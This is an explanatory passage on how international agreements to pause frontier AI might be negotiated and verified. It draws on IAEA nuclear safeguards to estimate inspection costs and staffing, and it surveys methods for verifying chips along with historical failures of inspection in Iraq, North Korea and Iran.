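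Gan assumes each country will cooperate only while its benefits from the pause exceed the cost of the monitoring needed to deter cheating. A shorter response time requires more monitoring. In the main example, the cost exceeds the benefits after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are not a forecast, but they show how cheaper monitoring could make a long pause possible.

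MIRI's draft addresses part of this problem by letting the executive council limit chip production and restricting research into better chips, but it does not remove existing chips. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling those chips and the factories that make them, which might force a cheating state to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

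The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers a less restrictive plan. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. Under the alternative, as Gan summarises it, Washington and Beijing reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Axios describes several companies in several countries advancing slowly under inspection. The plan would give people more of AI's benefits than MIRI's draft, but governments would have to supervise systems that could already do AI research. It would also need a five-year pause, much longer than the agreement in Gan's main example could last.

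Neither proposal settles exactly when to end the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have a several-year record of solving safety problems and agree that their methods work. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says the right conditions for relaxing such an agreement are still unclear. Without clear conditions, a country with a commercial or military reason to restart could claim that they had been met, while a country that was behind could deny it.

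### Whether governments could agree in time

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project's milder plan has drawn criticism from people who want faster AI progress and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that unpredictable and protectionist American policy is making international cooperation harder.

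MIRI answers that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis. It proposes building up to the treaty in six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited sharing of information. They would then set up secure communications and notify each other of large training runs. Later, they would test inspections before signing binding limits. The hotline that the two governments moved to set up in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, and the formal treaty to the fourth.

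A complete treaty almost certainly could not go from that point to full operation during an eight-month takeoff. The first START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent talks. Even if governments signed MIRI's draft on the first day, the 120 days for registering clusters would take up half the takeoff. The training limits would also miss much of the danger, because the leading developer would already have a model that could do research.

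A much smaller agreement might work if governments prepared it in advance. If the United States and China had already registered their clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and agreed how to prove that the chips were off, they could stop most frontier development within days, without first finding every university cluster. A cluster of 100 H100s would need almost four months to reach even 10^24 operations, and other countries are probably a couple of years behind. The halt could hold for several months, long enough to negotiate wider coverage. Its main weakness would be stolen or published models, since a few unregistered chips could run them.

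A slow takeoff would leave time to negotiate the full treaty, but the task would grow as more countries acquired large clusters and businesses came to depend more on AI. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder. He thinks a government that refuses inspections could later accept them, but that algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. If governments wait until they all want a treaty, its chip limits may therefore no longer work. Barnett recommends less demanding measures now, such as building location tracking into new chips and renting computing power to small customers instead of selling them chips.

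## Nuclear safeguards as a guide to the cost of inspecting many states

A treaty covering every large chip cluster would need inspectors in dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does comparable work, known as safeguards, by checking that governments are not diverting uranium and plutonium from power stations and laboratories to weapons. In 2023 it had safeguards agreements in force with 190 states and carried out 3,136 on-site checks. Its experience gives a rough idea of what inspection costs and how long it takes to persuade governments to accept it.

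### How inspectors account for uranium

A state starts by declaring its nuclear material. As Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains, each facility must list everything it holds, with the type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors compare the list with earlier ones and with their own measurements. The basic sum is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

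A plant that begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15 should have 105 left. If inspectors measure 104, either a kilogram is missing or the measurements are slightly wrong. The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. In 2022 the IAEA had more than 230,000 significant quantities under safeguards.

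Inspectors cannot watch all this material themselves, so they put seals on containers and equipment to reveal whether anyone has opened them. In 2023 they verified 26,000 seals and had 1,376 cameras in place. The IAEA uses cameras and radiation detectors to record long operations, such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks. Inspectors can also demand entry to a location with 24 hours' notice, and sometimes with only two hours' notice. They did this 149 times in 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*.

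Analysts then check the state's reports and the inspectors' findings against other evidence, such as news reports and satellite images. A government that lies has to make all of these agree. But the IAEA draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year, so an eight-month AI takeoff could begin and end between one year's conclusions and the next.

### Staff, budget and forty years of construction

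In 2022 the IAEA had 858 safeguards staff, a regular safeguards budget of €152 million and €26 million in extra contributions. With these it covered 1,353 facilities and other locations, and its inspectors spent 14,066 days in the field. For comparison, the American bureau that runs chip export controls had fewer than 600 employees around 2024.

According to an IAEA brochure, the core group has just over 275 inspectors. That works out to about 50 days in the field per inspector each year, with about two-thirds of the staff doing other work, such as analysing samples and maintaining equipment. A new agency for AI that hired only inspectors would be badly understaffed.

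The workload has changed little since. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. By mid-2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force.

Governments took about four decades to build this system. They founded the IAEA in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, came into force in 1970. In 1997, after inspectors had missed a weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives them more information and wider access. Each state had to accept the protocol separately, and by 2025, 144 of the 191 states had done so.

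### What each state, site and firm adds

Each additional state brings its own treaty negotiations, laws and national authority. The IAEA depends on these authorities to keep accounts of nuclear material and help inspectors get access. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states that year.

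Even states with almost nothing to inspect take up diplomats' time. In 2023, 100 of the 190 states under safeguards had a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most routine safeguards for states with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA decided in 2005 to replace the original protocol with a stricter one, but 21 states still had the original in 2023. The agency says it can no longer draw conclusions about states that keep it. An AI treaty might also have many members with hardly any chips, and inspectors would still need a way to notice if someone moved a large cluster to one of them.

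The burden per site is mainly visits and equipment. A company that opens a second data centre needs another set of inspections, cameras and perhaps sensors, even if the government has already agreed to all of this in principle.

The burden per firm is mostly confidentiality and audits. A developer with five data centres could keep one set of accounts and negotiate one agreement to protect its secrets, but it might have to satisfy five national authorities if the centres were in different countries. Krawec suggests that companies report their hardware privately to a central body, as states do with nuclear material, but rates the feasibility as low because no such body exists. A public database of news, patents and chip shipments would be much easier because independent researchers could build it without any government's consent.

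### A rough estimate for data centres

Dividing the IAEA's 2022 figures by its number of sites gives about €132,000, 0.63 staff and ten field days per site per year. The low estimate in the table assumes a data centre takes the same effort. The high estimate assumes that two inspectors spend two days at each data centre every two weeks, or 104 field days a year, and that staff and costs rise in proportion.

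| Data centres | Low: yearly cost | Low: staff | High: yearly cost | High: staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €1.3 million | 6 | €13 million | 63 |
| 100 | €13 million | 63 | €132 million | 630 |
| 1,000 | €132 million | 630 | €1.3 billion | 6,300 |

These are guesses about scale. The IAEA's sites range from large reprocessing plants to small laboratories, so the average describes few of them well. The low estimate for ten data centres is almost certainly too low, because six people could not run an international agency. The estimates exclude the cost of research on new verification devices and what states and companies would spend on compliance.

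Still, finding 6,300 qualified people would probably be much harder than finding the money. The highest cost figure is not much more than the $1.25 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX each month for chips. But 6,300 people is more than seven times the IAEA's safeguards staff, and many of them would need skills that AI companies also want.

The estimate also shows why an agreement needs a sensible minimum cluster size. If 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in separate clusters of 16 chips, the approximate limit in MIRI's draft treaty, there would be 12,500 clusters, about nine times as many sites as the IAEA covers. The treaty would avoid much of this work by requiring owners to move small clusters to shared facilities.

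Adding states without adding data centres would only slightly increase the number of inspectors. If each state needs one analyst, spreading 100 data centres over 50 states instead of two would require 48 more analysts. But the number of pairs of governments that might distrust each other would rise from one to 1,225. A central agency makes this manageable because each government has to trust only the agency, though all 50 must first agree on who runs it.

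### Where chips differ from uranium

Border guards can detect uranium and plutonium by their radiation, but AI chips give off no such signal. A reactor is almost impossible to move, whereas a company could empty a data centre over a few nights.

The more important difference is that chip inspectors need to know how the chips were used, as well as where they are. If a sealed container of plutonium is intact, nobody has used the plutonium in a bomb. But even if all 10,000 chips in a data center are still in their racks, they could have been used for the past month to design drugs or to train a forbidden model, and the building would look the same from outside. To find out which, inspectors may need information about a company's code and models, which are among its most valuable secrets. Nuclear plants have secrets too, but inspectors can weigh the fuel without learning most of them.

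Chips are in some respects easier to account for than nuclear material. They come in whole units with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them exactly instead of estimating how much powder is in a pipe. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip before it reached its first buyer.

The cost of inspection therefore depends heavily on what the rule forbids. An agreement to switch chips off would most resemble nuclear safeguards, because inspectors could seal the racks and check the electricity supply. An agreement that allowed some kinds of computing and forbade others would need technology the IAEA has never had to develop.

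### Which ways of checking chips are ready

Inspectors could already visit data centres, monitor their power use and examine cloud companies' billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 proposed measures by readiness and puts all three in its most advanced category. It rates location checks on chips as feasible soon, and cites an estimate that the network of several dozen servers needed for these checks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

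Identifying what a chip is computing is much harder. Software that looks at power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on a developer who is trying to disguise the work. Even without deception, false alarms could overwhelm inspectors. If the software misjudged 5% of 10,000 lawful jobs, inspectors would have 500 false alarms to investigate.

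Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that inspectors must confirm:

- The developer did the work it reported.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The reported data centres did no other large jobs.
- There are no unreported data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A cheat can choose the easiest way around the rules, so the chance of catching one is about equal to the detection rate of the weakest of the four checks. If the first three would catch 90% of cheats and the search for hidden sites only 40%, a careful cheat would build a hidden site and face a 40% risk of being caught. More visits to known data centres would not change that risk.

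Governments could start soonest with methods that rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. How well these work depends on how many people have to keep the secret. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure, while one with 20 people would have an 18% chance. Automated research would make secret projects harder to detect, since AI systems could replace many of the people who might talk.

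Baker and colleagues also describe devices that inspectors could add to existing data centres. Some would intercept data travelling between chips, and others would measure signs of activity such as power use. Measurements always have some error. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the computing on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5% would equal 5,000 chips. These could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three months, running at a quarter of their rated speed.

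Security features built into AI chips could give inspectors the most complete information, but existing features may be hackable, so insecure chips might need replacing. Governments would also have to trust the chipmakers. Baker and colleagues think several independent methods together could eventually give governments confidence, though they limit this claim to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

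*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains how inspectors might check a computation without seeing a company's secrets. While the developer's chips run, a trusted device calculates a short code from the data involved. The code reveals nothing useful, but it would no longer match if the developer later substituted different data. The developer then sends the original data to a neutral data centre that the governments have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, test the data against the rules and release only the result.

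This could remove one of companies' strongest objections to inspection. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) likewise argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of firms or states. But the neutral data centre would be a major target for spies, and every party would want to check the centre's machines for hidden flaws.

Harack and colleagues think rules about computing in data centres cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect devices outside the chips to be faster, perhaps taking only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, but say the cost and difficulty of doing this on a large scale are still unclear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a longer timetable for measures inside the chips. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years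 for new chips to become widespread, and gives six to eight years or more for the most important treaty measures. The two timetables are compatible because they mostly concern different equipment.

The next table combines these findings with a judgement about how each method's cost would grow as more states joined.

| Method | What it can show | Likely readiness | What more states would add |
|---|---|---|---|
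| Visits and chip counts | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Now | More travel and more access agreements |
| Satellite images and power records | Whether a large data centre exists | Now | Little, apart from more sites to watch |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and false reports | Soon | A separate effort to protect witnesses in each country |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Soon | Little, once the servers exist |
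| Network devices and power sensors | Whether computing matches the developer's report | Months to several years | Another government that must examine and trust the devices |
| Features inside chips | What a chip has computed, in most detail | Six to eight years or more | Another government that must trust the chip makers |

In a fast takeoff, inspectors would have only the first four methods and whatever devices were already in place. These may be enough to confirm that a few known clusters are off, but probably not that running clusters are doing only permitted research. A slow takeoff could leave time for the last two methods, if governments started early and chip production stayed concentrated enough for them to require the new designs.

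### One missed state

By 1991 Iraq had been under safeguards for almost two decades. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, and checked the material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely enter. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also started a crash programme to build a weapon with uranium from its declared reactor fuel.

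The inspectors had checked what they were supposed to check but had no good way to find what Iraq had left out. The failure had lasting consequences. Iraq endured years of sanctions and intrusive inspections, and lingering doubts about its weapons helped the United States and Britain justify invading in 2003, when Iraq no longer had an active nuclear weapons programme. An AI agreement that allowed inspections only of declared data centres could fail in the same way.

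In 1992, inspectors' analysis of samples from North Korea suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them into two suspected waste sites, expelled inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years between the first warning and the first test but failed to stop it. More inspectors would not have helped much, because the difficulty was agreeing on a response that was strong enough and did not start a war.

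War can also interrupt inspections. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency stopped its verification work in Iran, according to IAEA (2025). The agency aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but according to an EU statement, it could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. IAEA (2026) says the agency cannot rule out diversion without Iran's declarations and access to its sites. An air strike on a data centre might similarly leave inspectors unsure how many chips had survived and where they had gone.

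In AI, how much it would matter to miss a state depends on how many chips it has and how far it is from the frontier. Customs records suggest that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, which would leave about 18% for all other countries. That would be 3.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A state with a tenth of that share, or 360,000, could train a model with 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

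In an eight-month takeoff, such a state would probably be too far behind to overtake the leader unless it stole the leader's software, so an agreement could work without it for a while. In a six-year takeoff, it could buy more chips, hire researchers and learn from published models. The agreement's members might then have to persuade it to join, and the IAEA's experience with the Additional Protocol suggests that some states would still not have joined after six years.
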